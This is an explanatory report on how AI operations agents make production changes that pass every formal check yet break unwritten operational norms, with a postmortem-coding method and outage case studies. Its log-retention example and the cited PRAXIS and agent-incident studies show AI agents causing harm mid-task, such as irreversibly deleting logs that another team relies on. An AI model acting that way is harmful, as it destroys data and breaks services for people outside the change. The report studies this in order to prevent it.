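# Catching AI agents' changes that pass every check yet break unstated operational norms

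## How production changes are checked, and what the checks leave out

Companies that run large online services constantly release code, edit settings, load data, grant permissions and replace servers. Any such alteration to a running system is a production change, and production changes cause most of these companies' outages. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* draws on thousands of postmortems, its engineers' written accounts of outages, and attributes 37% of outages between 2010 and 2017 to new program versions and another 31% to new configuration. Engineers therefore require a change to pass formal checks (tests, validators, reviews, policy rules and health checks) before it goes further.

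People used to make these changes by hand or with scripts, but operations agents now make some of them. These are programs in which a language model investigates a problem in a running system and then acts on what it finds. Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent can restart services, resize machines, edit configuration and assign access roles. In one mode a person approves each action, and in another the agent acts without approval. Microsoft controls what the agent can reach separately, through permissions. An agent from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, may propose undoing a release, raising a rate limit or adding database capacity, but it acts only after approval. Coding agents change production less directly, by editing program code or the files that describe infrastructure.

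Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage costs. The agent finds that the payments service keeps its logs for 90 days and that the payments team rarely opens old ones, so it shortens the retention period to 30 days. The syntax is valid, the tests pass, a reviewer approves and company policy allows the new value. The setting rolls out to a few groups of logs first and then to the rest, and error rates stay flat. At the end of the month, the finance team's reconciliation job fails because it reads payment logs up to 60 days old, and those older than 30 days have been deleted.

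### The path of a change

The earliest checks analyze a change without running it. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026) applies three such checks to infrastructure code. A validator rejects arguments that the cloud provider does not support, a planning step rejects references to undeclared resources, and a policy engine rejects code that would deploy but breaks a written rule. Passing these checks does not establish that a change is a good idea. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) cites earlier research in which generated infrastructure code deployed successfully far more often than it did what the user meant.

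Static checks can test more than syntax. Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services* recommends validating meaning where possible, for example with an alert when a configuration has shrunk by some percentage since the last version. In the log example, a similar alert would have caught the two-thirds drop in the retention period. But it would also have fired on every legitimate saving of that size, and the company had asked for savings.

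Tests run the change outside production, so they reveal only faults that the test environment can reproduce. AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments* describes two changes that passed every test and then caused errors. In the first case, each service in the test environment had only one server. In the second, there were several servers, but engineers had updated them all at once to save time. In both cases, the old and new versions never ran side by side, as they do during a real rollout. AWS now continues its rollback tests until every batch job has run at least once. To catch the retention change this way, the payments team would need the finance team's job and 60 days of realistic logs in its test environment. Configuration is also hard to test. Rickard points out in *Why Do Configuration Changes Cause Outages?* that some settings have to differ between development and production,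 and that internet routing is very hard to imitate.

A human reviewer can stop a change that breaks an unwritten rule, but only if that reviewer knows the rule. Here the reviewer works on the payments team and sees one number replace another. Agents also make reviewers less likely to catch such changes by producing so much code to review. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people who build software engineering agents. One recalled weeks with a few hundred lines of new code, compared with 10,000 or 20,000 lines now, and said people "have started to give up" on reading it.

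Policy rules block a whole category of action every time, whoever attempts it, but only if someone has thought to prohibit that category. Microsoft's agent, for example, never runs delete or remove commands, but its write commands can modify any resource its permissions cover. A command that shortens a retention period would get past such a rule because it only updates a setting, even though the change later causes data to be deleted.

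The next check exposes the change to real traffic. Google's *Canarying Releases* defines canarying as a partial, time-limited deployment of a change, together with its evaluation. A small part of the service, the canary, receives the change, and engineers compare it with the unchanged remainder, the control. If the change makes 20% of requests fail and the canary takes 5% of traffic, only 1% of all requests fail. Whether the comparison reveals a fault depends on the canary's size and duration, the time of day (performance faults tend to appear only under heavy load) and the choice of metrics. Google suggests at most a dozen metrics and, for its sample web service, prefers error codes and response times because users notice those. Shortening log retention affects neither, because the payments service writes logs but doesn't need old ones, so the canary and control look identical.

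Staged rollout extends the same idea to growing shares of a system. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov et al., 2026) describes a typical arrangement. A change first runs on copied traffic in a pre-production tier, then goes to a few machines or one small region, and then spreads. At each step, an automated system watches the changed machines for a set period (the bake time) and compares their metrics with fixed limits or an unchanged control group. If a health check fails, the rollout pauses or reverses. Every code and configuration change at Meta goes through this process, which each year stops a significant number of faults that had passed all earlier tests.

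The same engineers acknowledge gaps in these checks. Some faults show only after hours of traffic, but a rollout cannot wait indefinitely while others queue behind it. Other faults surface in services that the person deploying the change does not own and may not have heard of. To catch these, Meta searches past data for services whose behaviour is correlated and runs their health checks too. A job that runs once a month would give that search very little data to correlate, and its failure would come weeks after a bake time of hours or even days had ended.

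The last safeguard is rollback, which returns a system to its state before the change. It works only if that state still exists. AWS gives the example of a new version that compresses the data it stores, which the old version then cannot read. Deleting logs is worse because the loss is permanent, as AWS warns in *How do I restore or prevent deletion of logs or log groups*. In Amazon's CloudWatch service, shortening the retention period deletes all logs older than the new limit. According to AWS's *put-retention-policy*, deletion typically takes up to 72 hours after logs reach their limit. An operator who sets the period back to 90 days at the end of the month will recover none of the deleted logs.

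Whether the finance team's complaint arrives too late depends on the product. According to Microsoft's *Manage data retention in a Log Analytics workspace*, Azure waits 30 days after someone shortens a table's total retention before it removes any data, so on that service the complaint could still have arrived in time.

### Operational norms

The rule that the agent broke was, roughly, to keep payment logs until finance has closed the month. We assume that anyone who has been on call at month's end knows it. An operational norm is a rule like this that experienced operators of a system follow. It is unstated when it doesn't appear in any document or check that the agent encounters. A rule on an internal page that the agent never opens is therefore as unstated for the agent as one that only an engineer remembers.

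Many norms limit how much to change at once, how quickly, or how far a value may move. AWS has a written rule, which it counts among the most important for its own deployments, to avoid touching more than one Availability Zone (an isolated group of data centres) in a region at the same time. A newcomer could not work that out from the syntax of a deployment command. Ownership norms concern who relies on a thing and whom to ask before changing it. The retention rule is mainly an ownership norm, though it also implies a limit. Timing norms forbid otherwise harmless actions at certain times, such as restarting the payments database during the monthly close.

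Finally, operators never touch some things, or never touch them from certain places. For example, a test suite must not write to the production database. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) found this hazard among 72 agent incidents with real-world harm. In 62 of them, there was no attacker, and the agent did its task but missed an ordinary danger.

These rules go unwritten partly because people learn them through experience. *A Self-Defining Operator for Distributed Applications* (2026) describes experienced operators as working from a mental model of a system's dependencies, settings and past failures, which lets them recognise kinds of fault they have met before. Current operations agents start each incident without such a model. Organisations do record these lessons, but often only after the outage that taught them. After its outages of 2025, the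 internet infrastructure company Cloudflare put together an "Engineering Codex" of practices, which it announced in *Code Orange* (2026).

Other rules seem too obvious to mention. *Separation of Skilling Context for Standard Operating Procedure-based Agents* (2026) describes a company procedure that requires a manager's approval for expenses above $250. The procedure doesn't specify whether exactly $250 counts or where to find the manager's identification number, but staff manage anyway. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) built 205 simulated requests with unstated requirements of this general kind, and the best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them. The test used models from early 2026 in simulated worlds, so the result is better evidence that models miss unstated requirements than of how often they miss them now.

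A third obstacle is that the right rule depends on the service. Thirty days of logs may be enough for a web server but far too little for a payments system. *Diviner* (2026), which describes an agent for diagnosing faults in large-scale infrastructure, notes that ownership, system layout and working practices differ between services and change over time. Written rules therefore have to be specific to each service and updated as it changes.

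People fill the gaps by asking one another. An engineer whom Lyu and colleagues interviewed would ask the developer for the reason behind a piece of code, "but the model has no way to ask". Many agents can now message a colleague, so the harder part is realising that there is something to ask about.

In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked a coding agent to write the function that sets up a document-search component in an existing project, and gave it all the source code the function depended on. The agent's version ran without error but failed every test, because it broke two conventions that the project had never stated. First, the project wraps each user's query in a template before converting it to numbers for comparison, so stored text has to go through the same template, and the agent left that step out. Second, other parts of the program look up their language model in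 a shared registry. The agent's function didn't register its model there, so those parts silently fall back to a default. The log of the agent's reasoning contains no search for either convention and no sign of doubt.

The model in that experiment, DeepSeek-V3.2, is no longer among the strongest, and a better one might have inferred the template. But the benchmark caught the failure only because its tests happened to cover both conventions. In the log example, no test covered the finance team's job, and a more capable agent with the same information would have passed the same checks.

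### The expert-objection test

Many changes that slip past the checks are ordinary bugs, which call for better testing. A change is a norm violation if an operator who knows the system, shown the change and its route into production beforehand, would have objected. The operator must judge it beforehand because everyone objects after an outage. The objection must also come from knowledge of how the system runs. Otherwise, any typo that the reviewer missed but a closer reader would catch would count as a norm violation.

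The retention change clearly fails this test, and so does a case in AWS's *It passed every check and still broke production* (2026), a composite story by the company's support staff based on several financial firms. A bank's team had settled on one fixed build of its operating system for production, but a change referred to a release candidate instead. The code compiled, the tests passed and a reviewer approved the change. A mismatch between software libraries then cut an administration tool off from its database. An engineer who knew the team's convention would have questioned that line. Because the story is a composite, it illustrates this type of failure but doesn't show how common it is.

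By contrast, the defect that Google built into its sample application for teaching is a new version that fails a fifth of its requests. An operator who saw that this release had passed its tests and would next go through a canary would have no reason to object, because new code sometimes fails and the canary is there to detect it.

AWS describes two servers that send each other a heartbeat signal every five seconds, each closing the connection if the signal does not arrive in time. A deployment raises the interval to ten seconds. During the rollout, updated servers signal every ten seconds while servers on the old version still require a signal every five, so connections drop across the fleet. AWS notes that the edit looks like "just a number change" and that such faults are hard to spot by reading code or design documents, so it tests for them explicitly.

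An operator who had been through a similar rollout would have objected and asked for two steps, first making every server tolerate a ten-second gap and then slowing the signal. An equally senior colleague might well have approved the change as it stood. Because the same edit is harmless when made in two steps, the test of whether an operator would object has to consider how a change is rolled out as well as the change itself. When competent operators would disagree like this, the case is unclear, and any count of norm violations should list it separately.

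## Collecting and coding outage postmortems

Published postmortems give evidence of which norms real changes break, which the invented log-retention example and AWS's composite bank story cannot. Companies don't write them for researchers, though, and turning them into data takes five steps. A researcher chooses sources, sets rules for which reports to keep, extracts the facts from each report, and codes those facts by sorting them into fixed categories. A second person then codes the same reports to test whether both people understand the categories the same way.

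### Choosing sources

The easiest place to start is with the public lists of postmortem links that engineers maintain. For *Failures and Fixes*, Sillito and Kutomi (2020) pooled the reports from ten such lists and looked at 584 of them in random order to find 15 with enough detail. They were studying how engineers respond to outages, so a report had to explain how the failure happened and how engineers detected, investigated and ended it. Most companies described the cause and the repair but left out the detection and the investigation. Sillito and Kutomi attribute this to the fact that companies often publish these reports to reassure users that the problem won't recur.

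The Verica Open Incident Database (VOID) is a larger collection of public outage reports, to which anyone in the field can contribute. In *Understanding Software Failures Through Incident Report Analysis*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Aldea (2025) started with 1,301 VOID reports from 2022 to 2024. Of these, 33 had no text, and a typical entry was little more than a notice that a service had a problem and that engineers had fixed it. Aldea dropped those under 750 characters, leaving 348 reports. Of these, 313 date from 2022, so the sample barely covers 2023 and 2024.

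Cloud providers' status pages list many small outages but often don't explain them. Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues (2025) collected status-page entries and users' complaints in *Cloud Uptime Archive*. Of the 2020 cloud outages they read by hand, 46% had no stated root cause. AWS gave a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

Some providers also publish longer reviews after an outage, and Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 of them for *CloudIR-Bench*. They considered nine providers and rejected CircleCI, Notion and Alibaba Cloud because most of their reports contained too little about causes and repairs. They also left out AWS because it had only 17 reports, though these were thorough. Atlassian supplied 429 of the 950 reports, Google Cloud 176, GitHub 144, Azure 120 and Google Workspace 81. A study of norms should include AWS, since 17 thorough reports may reveal more unwritten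 rules than several hundred short ones.

With all these sources, an outsider has to rely on the company's account of what happened. Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, also publishes its engineers' task lists, code reviews and code changes, so a researcher can compare an incident report with what engineers wrote at the time. Pope and Sillito (2026) found 560 incident reports on Wikimedia's public list and analysed the 477 written between 2015 and 2024. The records are incomplete, though, as 30% of the 1,362 follow-up actions in those reports link to no task or code review. Wikimedia is also a single organisation, and its practices may differ from those elsewhere.

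Interviews can supply details that companies leave out of public postmortems. Sillito and Kutomi collected another 15 incidents by interviewing eight engineers for about an hour each. In one, servers ran out of disk space because every installation left the previous version behind. A colleague had been running a clean-up script by hand, and after he left the team, nobody knew it needed running. A public postmortem could easily have mentioned only the full disk. However, interviews depend on memory, and some of the engineers chose incidents from years earlier.

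### Deciding which reports to keep

The researcher should fix the inclusion rules before reading the reports, as Sillito and Kutomi did, to reduce the temptation to keep those that suit the theory. Two rules are enough for a study of unstated norms. The company must identify the production change involved, and it must describe the change's path well enough for a coder to judge at least one formal check.

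Length is a poor substitute for these rules. Aldea's length cut-off is easy to automate, but two sentences about a forgotten clean-up routine are more useful here than a long report that only apologizes. Duplicates also need a rule, because one fault can disrupt several products and lead to a report for each. Tran and colleagues kept the earliest report under each incident number.

It also helps to record why each report was rejected. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether the rules have removed a whole type of outage, such as those engineers fixed too quickly to write much about.

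### The coding sheet

Each remaining report gets one row on a coding sheet. Two fields, the trigger and the latent defect, need care because postmortems often fail to distinguish them. The trigger is the event that starts an outage, and the latent defect is the older fault that the event exposes. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's public cases, the system automatically replaced its main database server (the trigger) and then failed to switch to the backup because of a defect that engineers already knew about (the latent defect).

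The coder gives every formal check one of three codes. "Absent" means the change never went through the check. "Passed" means the check could have caught the fault but let the change through, as when a reviewer knows a rule and overlooks the breach. "Unable to see the fault" means the check ran but measured nothing that the fault affected, as with the canary in the log-retention example.

The coder should phrase the norm as an instruction that someone could have followed before the change, such as "Keep payment logs until finance has closed the month." An instruction like "Don't delete logs that somebody needs" is too vague, because an operator couldn't tell which logs those are.

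As an example, Tran and colleagues reproduce a short Google report on delayed email in Gmail. The table shows the report's row as a column. Each entry is marked as stated by Google, inferred by the coder, or unknown.

| Field | What the coder records | Gmail, 27 April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The event that started the outage | A configuration change, of a kind that engineers make to improve performance (stated) |
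| Latent defect | The older fault that the event exposed | Perhaps a weakness in how Gmail routes traffic during configuration changes (inferred from the planned repairs) |
| Route | The channel by which the change reached production | Configuration, sent everywhere at once (inferred) |
| Formal checks | Absent, passed or unable to see the fault, for each check | Staged rollout: absent (inferred). Tests, validation and review: unknown |
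| Norm broken | The rule, as an instruction | Roll out configuration changes in stages (inferred) |
| Who knew it | One person, a team, another team or the whole company | Google's reliability engineers in general (inferred from an older book); the team involved: unknown |
| Time to harm | From the change to the first damage | Unknown |
| Reversibility | What a rollback could and could not restore | Rollback ended the outage, which lasted 65 minutes (stated). Whether any rejected email was lost: unknown |

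Very little of this row comes directly from Google's account. Google reports when email delivery began to fail but not when the change happened, so the coder can't tell whether a longer bake time would have helped. The entries for the route, the missing check and the norm all depend on one planned repair, to roll out future changes "in stages instead of globally".

Google's *Introduction* to its 2016 book on running large services recommends progressive rollouts for changes, so the norm was in print six years before the outage. The coder should enter it as a written norm whose enforcement is unknown. Counting it as unstated would require evidence that the engineers or tools making this change never encountered it.

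### Checking agreement between coders

Two people who agree on most reports may do so partly by luck, especially if one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of reports on which the coders agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each assigned categories at random but used each category as often as before. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Suppose two coders read 20 reports and decide whether each change broke a norm.

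| | Coder B: norm broken | Coder B: no norm broken | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: norm broken | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Coder A: no norm broken | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 20 |

The two coders agree on 16 of the 20 reports, so pₒ is 0.80. Coder A finds a broken norm in 45% of reports and coder B in 35%. By chance, both would answer yes in 0.45 × 0.35 = 0.1575 of cases and no in 0.55 × 0.65 = 0.3575, so pₑ is 0.515. Kappa is then (0.80 − 0.515) / (1 − 0.515), or about 0.59.

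If broken norms were rarer, the same 80% agreement would be weaker evidence of reliable coding. Suppose both coders found a broken norm in one report, each found one in two reports where the other found none, and both found none in the remaining 15. Agreement would still be 16 out of 20, but kappa would fall to 0.22.

Twenty reports are also too few for a precise estimate. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around the 0.59 runs from about 0.23 to 0.95. Narrowing the interval to 0.1 on either side would take roughly 260 reports.

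Real studies have reached higher kappa values on easier questions. In Tran and colleagues' study, two authors independently marked the summary, root cause and repair in each report. Their kappa was 0.89 to 0.91 for Azure and the two Google sources, but only 0.63 to 0.64 for GitHub and Atlassian. Their task was mostly to locate passages in a text. Deciding which norm a change broke, and who knew about it, takes more judgement, so kappa for those fields will probably be lower. Kappa should be reported separately for each field, since a high value for the trigger could mask a low one for the norm in an average.

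When kappa is low, the coders should discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definition and then code a fresh batch of postmortems. Settling the old cases by discussion doesn't show that the new definition works.

A language model can do much of the coding. Aldea had GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from 2025, assign categories such as cause and severity to all 348 reports, then compared its answers on 34 of them with one student's labels. The average kappa was 0.82, and Aldea summarizes the model's performance in the thesis as accuracy above 80%. The model usually agreed with the student, but because only one person labeled the reports, the comparison doesn't measure how often two people would agree with each other.

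Talluri and colleagues were more cautious. They had three models vote on each answer. They used the models only for fields where the models had matched human labels more than 70% of the time, and people coded the other fields.

Current models are considerably stronger and should extract plainly stated facts more reliably. But no model can recover a fact the company left out of its postmortem, and a model may invent a plausible norm to fill the gap. A sensible precaution is to require a supporting quotation for every entry marked "stated", whether a person or a model made it.

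### How often changes cause outages

Engineers often repeat that changes cause about 70% of outages. The figure comes from Google's *Introduction*, which gives no dataset, period or definition of an outage. In its postmortem analysis, Google found a similar share, with new program versions and configuration changes together triggering 68% of outages. Google also sorted these outages by root cause. Software faults were the most common at 41%, followed by failures in the development process at 20%, while deployment planning accounted for only 7%. A release can trigger an outage whose root cause is an old software fault, so the coding sheet records trigger and root cause separately.

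A figure of 54% for the Chinese internet company Baidu also circulates. Aldea attributes it to *Identifying Bad Software Changes via Multimodal Anomaly Detection for Online Service Systems* (2021), but that paper's own data come from a large commercial bank, where bad changes caused about 50.4% of incidents. The Baidu figure is therefore second-hand and deserves little weight unless we know what Baidu counted.

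Aldea's own result also happens to be 54%. With notices of planned maintenance removed, the model attributed 162 of 301 incidents to changes, although the thesis gives 56% in its discussion. The 54% figure covers only outages that companies chose to publish in some detail, and it relies on the model's labels.

The apparent importance of changes also depends on whether a study counts incidents or measures harm. In *Incidents*, an engineer's analysis of outages, changes were the most common trigger but accounted for only about a third of the total harm to customers. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How to Manage Change-Induced Incidents?*, studied only incidents caused by changes, so their sample can show how such incidents unfold but not what fraction of all incidents they make up.

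All these figures give the share of outages that came from changes. The share of changes that lead to an outage is far smaller. Kapel, Lennartz and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Change*, examined 175,000 changes that the Dutch bank ING made in one year and linked about 2.4% of them to serious incidents.

The true rate may be higher, because the link depends on an engineer naming the change in the incident record. *On the Difficulty of Identifying Incident-Inducing Changes* (Kapel, Cruz and colleagues, 2024) found that few records do so, because engineers are under pressure to restore service. The paper also mixes up the two questions. It cites the 70% figure as the change failure rate, but defines that rate as the percentage of deployments that cause a failure.

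*RippleGUItester* (Su, Pradel and Chen, 2026) reports a similar rate for bugs, which are much more common than outages. Of 97,347 changes that Firefox developers merged between 2019 and 2025, 12.2% introduced a new bug despite tests and code review.

None of these studies separates broken norms from ordinary mistakes. Their figures show that changes are the right place to look, but not how often an unstated norm is involved.

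### Biases and how to reduce them

Companies mostly publish outages that customers noticed. The engineers Sillito and Kutomi interviewed showed a similar bias, preferring to talk about memorable incidents. The outages most relevant here may go unpublished. Google tells its engineers that postmortems are especially valuable for incidents that set off no alarm, because such incidents probably reveal gaps in monitoring.

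Researchers can reduce this bias by using an organisation's complete incident list, as Pope and Sillito did with Wikimedia, or by asking engineers about routine failures. Users' complaints offer a partial check on what a company reports. Talluri and colleagues found that complaints coincided with four of GitHub's five major outages and two of AWS's four, but with few of the minor ones. Even with these additions, a collection of postmortems is better evidence that a type of failure exists than of how common it is.

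Postmortems also leave out the changes that did no harm. If most outages in a collection involve a configuration change that went everywhere at once, the practice may be dangerous, or the companies may just do it often. A comparison group can help distinguish between these explanations. Pope and Sillito drew a random sample of 500 ordinary tasks and code reviews from the same period as their incidents.

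*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 defects that escaped testing with the same number that testing caught, drawing both sets from the same projects so that differences between projects wouldn't distort the result. Three researchers checked 400 of the automatic labels and found 12 wrong. A study of norms could use this design to compare changes that caused outages with changes that a formal check stopped.

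Suppose a researcher takes 50 changes that caused incidents and 50 harmless ones from the same company, and finds that 30 of the first group and 10 of the second skipped the staged rollout. The odds of having skipped it are 30 to 20 among the harmful changes and 10 to 40 among the harmless ones, a sixfold difference. These numbers alone don't give a failure rate, because the researcher chose how many changes of each kind to include. Calculating one also requires knowing what share of all the company's changes cause incidents. If that share were 2.4%, as at ING, about 6.9% of changes that skipped the rollout would cause an incident, compared with 1.2% of those that went through it.

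Companies also choose what to include in a postmortem. If a postmortem doesn't mention a canary, there may have been none, it may have passed, or the writer may have thought it uninteresting. The coder should enter "unknown" and report how many entries in each field are unknown. If the code reviews are public, the coder can look for the missing fact there. Otherwise, it is best to ask someone who was present.

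Hindsight is the most serious problem for a study of norms. An outage often needs several conditions at once, and Sillito and Kutomi describe one that required three. Afterward, a coder can turn any of those conditions into a rule that somebody should have followed. Google sensibly advises incident reviewers to assume that the people involved made the best choices they could with the information they had, but coding needs a stricter rule. The coder should record a norm as broken only if there is evidence of it from before the outage, such as an older postmortem, a code review comment or a routine that other teams already followed. For unwritten norms, the evidence may have to come from interviews with operators who weren't involved in the outage.

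The expert-objection test is another safeguard if the experts don't know the outcome. Tran and colleagues deleted sentences that revealed the cause from their incident summaries so that language models couldn't copy the answer. A researcher can do the same for people by describing each change and how it reached production, leaving out everything that happened afterwards, and mixing the harmful changes with harmless ones. Experienced operators then say which changes they would have stopped, and why. If they object to the harmless changes just as often, the supposed norm is probably a product of hindsight.

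## Failures that the checks could not observe

In two of the largest cloud outages of 2025, a change went through a staged rollout with healthy metrics and then brought down a service around the world. On the coding sheet, such a rollout counts as "unable to see the fault". Rollouts commonly miss faults for three reasons. The rollout may never trigger the faulty part of the change (an unexercised path). The harm may take longer to build up than the bake time allows (a delayed effect). Or two versions or automated processes may each be acceptable alone but cause harm together (an interaction).

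### Unexercised path

A rollout tests only the code that runs during it. In this class of failure, the faulty code is in production throughout the rollout, but no input or event triggers it. Extending the bake time doesn't help unless the triggering input or event occurs in the added time.

Google Cloud's outage of 12 June 2025 is one example. Ventrata, an affected customer, reproduces Google's full report in its notice *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025). The outage began in Service Control, the program that checks each request to Google's cloud services against policies and quotas (limits on use). Each region runs its own copy of Service Control with its own policy database, but Google copies policy data to all regions almost instantly.

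On 29 May, Google added a new kind of quota check to Service Control. The new version went out region by region without trouble, because the new code would run only when a policy required it, and none did yet. On 12 June, at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, a policy that required it entered the databases with some fields blank. Within seconds, every region had a copy. The new code tried to read a missing value, did not handle the error, and crashed Service Control, which then kept restarting and crashing in every region.

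TrustLayer's *Google Cloud Major Outage* quotes Google's first statement, which blamed an "invalid automated quota update". The full report does not specify whether a person or a program created the policy.

The healthy metrics from the rollout were evidence only about the old code. Google's engineers had built in a "red button" to turn off the part of the program that serves the new policies. They identified the cause within 10 minutes and had turned that part off everywhere within 40. Smaller regions recovered first, but the large us-central-1 region took up to 2 hours 40 minutes, because all its Service Control tasks restarted at once and overloaded the database they read from. Programs normally avoid this by waiting a random, increasing time before each retry, but Service Control didn't. The mass restart was arguably a second unexercised path, since a whole large region rarely restarts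 at once.

Google's report states that a feature flag would have caught the fault in staging. A feature flag lets engineers install new code turned off and then turn it on gradually. Google does this region by region and project by project, starting with its own internal projects. But if engineers had turned the flag on everywhere by 12 June without ever creating a policy that used the new check, every stage would have looked as healthy as the original rollout, and the blank fields would have caused the same crash.

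The first stage also needed input that would make the new code run. Engineers could have written a policy that used the new check, loaded it in one test region, and tried versions with missing fields. An easier safeguard is to count how often the new code runs. Here the count would have been zero in every region, and a rollout tool could pass a stage only after the count rises.

Feature flags also bring risks. Google Cloud (2025) describes an outage on 19 May 2025 that began when a configuration change mistakenly disabled a feature flag in Compute Engine, Google's virtual machine service. The disruption lasted 8 hours and 42 minutes.

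Infrastructure can also have unexercised paths. In October 2026, a London data centre that Google uses was running on one of its two mains supplies because engineers had opened the circuit breaker on the other for repairs. According to Google Cloud, a cable fault then cut the working supply, and the backup generators didn't start. Their controller measured voltage on the mains side of the open breaker, where the disconnected supply was still live, so it registered healthy power. The batteries ran down within minutes, and the resulting disruption lasted about six hours.

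Opening the breaker had done no harm until the other supply failed. Engineers had run a quarterly generator test less than a week earlier, but it evidently didn't reproduce this combination. Afterwards, they ran full tests, cutting the active supply and checking that the generators started by themselves. The equivalent for software is to test a fallback both in the system's normal state and in the state the change will leave it in.

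### Delayed effect

When a change has a delayed effect, the faulty part runs from the start, but the harm stays too small for the checks to detect until the bake time has ended. A longer bake time would reveal this kind of fault, unlike the one in Google's June outage.

One engineer told Sillito and Kutomi about a release whose new code wrote logs faster than before. The tests passed because they ended before the disks could fill. In production, the disks filled and the system failed. The first alert, which the engineer called "pretty generic", was for slow responses. An alert for disk usage would have come sooner and pointed towards the cause. The engineer listed disk space among the things the team measured, so the team probably had the data but no suitable alert.

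The responders traced the full disks to the logs and then to the code change. Rolling back the change stopped the excess logging but didn't free the space, so they also had to delete logs by hand, and the whole repair took hours.

Sillito and Kutomi don't give the size of the disks or the rate of logging, but a calculation with invented numbers shows how such a fault can get through a rollout:

time to fill = free space / net growth per day

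Suppose each server has a 500 GB disk with 300 GB in use. A clean-up job normally deletes old logs as fast as the service writes new ones, so usage stays level. The new code writes an extra 50 GB a day that the job doesn't delete. With 200 GB free, the disk will be full in four days.

Azure Front Door, Microsoft's global network for delivering web content, has different rollout periods for different types of change (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025, *Azure Front Door*). The table applies these periods to the invented disk to make the example realistic.

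| Period | Microsoft's use of it | Disk usage at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | Worldwide rollout of customers' settings, before November 2025 | 300.3 GB (60.1%) |
| 45 minutes | The same rollout, after Microsoft slowed it down | 301.6 GB (60.3%) |
| 12 hours | Minimum bake time for security data, such as attack signatures | 325 GB (65%) |
| 2 weeks | Worldwide rollout of new software | Full since day 4 |

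Only the two-week rollout lasts long enough for a disk to fill. It would also limit the damage, since on day 4 only the servers in the early stages would have the new code. With the shorter periods, the change would reach every server before anyone noticed, and all the disks would fill at about the same time.

A conventional alert at 85% usage would go off after two and a half days, which is a day and a half before the disks fill but two days after a 12-hour bake has ended. A check on the trend would catch the problem during the bake. After 12 hours, the canary's disk usage has grown by 25 GB and the control's hasn't grown at all. At that rate, the canary's remaining 175 GB will last three and a half days, so a rule that stops any rollout with a projected time to fill under 30 days would stop this one.

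Early warnings can also come from a different metric. Another of Sillito and Kutomi's interviews covered a defect in reading cached data that gradually slowed a service. Error messages appeared in the logs several hours before the response time crossed its alert threshold. The test environment could not have revealed the defect, because its simpler cache never ran the faulty code.

Monitoring trends doesn't help when the harm appears all at once. In one public report from Sillito and Kutomi's sample, a team changed its database setup, and everything looked fine until traffic reached its daily peak and the database couldn't keep up. Catching that fault would have required a bake time that included a peak.

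### Interaction

Some faults arise only when two components interact. AWS's two servers with different heartbeat intervals, described earlier, are a simple example. A test of either version alone would pass no matter how long it ran.

The AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 had the same structure, but with two copies of one program. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to the software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database service on which many other AWS services depend. A component called the Planner regularly writes a new plan, which lists the servers that should receive traffic for each of the database's addresses. Three identical programs called Enactors, each in a different Availability Zone, independently apply these plans to DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. The outage happened in four steps (the plan numbers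 are invented):

1. Enactor A checks that plan 100 is newer than the plan in force and starts to apply it, but unusual delays hold it up.
2. The Planner keeps producing plans. Enactor B quickly applies plan 140 to every address and starts its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than 140.
3. Enactor A finally reaches the database's main regional address and replaces plan 140 with plan 100. It doesn't repeat its check, which is now out of date.
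4. Enactor B's clean-up deletes plan 100 because it is so old. Plan 100 is now in force, so the main address loses all its servers.

The deletion also prevented any Enactor from applying another plan, so engineers had to repair the system by hand. New connections to the database in the region began failing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, and the engineers restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m.

Recovery exposed further problems, which lasted until the following afternoon. The software that manages AWS's physical servers had to re-establish contact with so many of them that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no recovery procedure for that situation. Later, new machines entered service before their network settings had arrived, so health checks failed on parts of the load-balancing system that were working properly. Automation then removed those parts from service until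 engineers turned the automation off.

Each safeguard in the address system worked when considered alone. Enactor A correctly found that its plan was newer when it made its check. Each DNS update was a transaction, so an address always received one complete plan rather than a mixture of two. The clean-up deleted only plans that were far out of date. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?*, the designers expected Enactors to race each other and tolerated it, because even an old plan would be consistent and updates normally finished quickly. An old plan was harmless until another Enactor deleted it. AWS's account of the trigger includes no new software version, so a canary would have had nothing to compare.

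Ordinary tests rarely produce this sequence, because it depends on one program being slow at exactly the wrong time. Sillito and Kutomi found the same problem in other incidents, including one that required two processes to crash almost simultaneously. Engineers can look for such faults directly by pausing one Enactor for a long time in a test environment while the others continue.

A more thorough method is model checking, in which a program explores every possible order of events in a simplified description of the system. Younas (2025) worked out a likely sequence of events from AWS's report and modelled it for Spin, a model checker. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) builds on that model, starting from ChatGPT's translation of it into TLA+, a language for describing systems. *Going Beyond an Incident Report with TLA+* uses model checking to analyse a 28-day outage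 at Azure that involved a work dispatcher and its workers.

People wrote these models after the outages, when they already knew which parts to include. Choosing those parts is harder beforehand. A model of the Enactors that omitted the clean-up would have shown only that an old plan can replace a new one, which the designers had accepted.

Two simpler repairs would also stop the sequence. An Enactor could repeat its age check as part of each DNS update, and the clean-up could skip any plan in use. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide and promised to fix the race and add protections before turning them back on.

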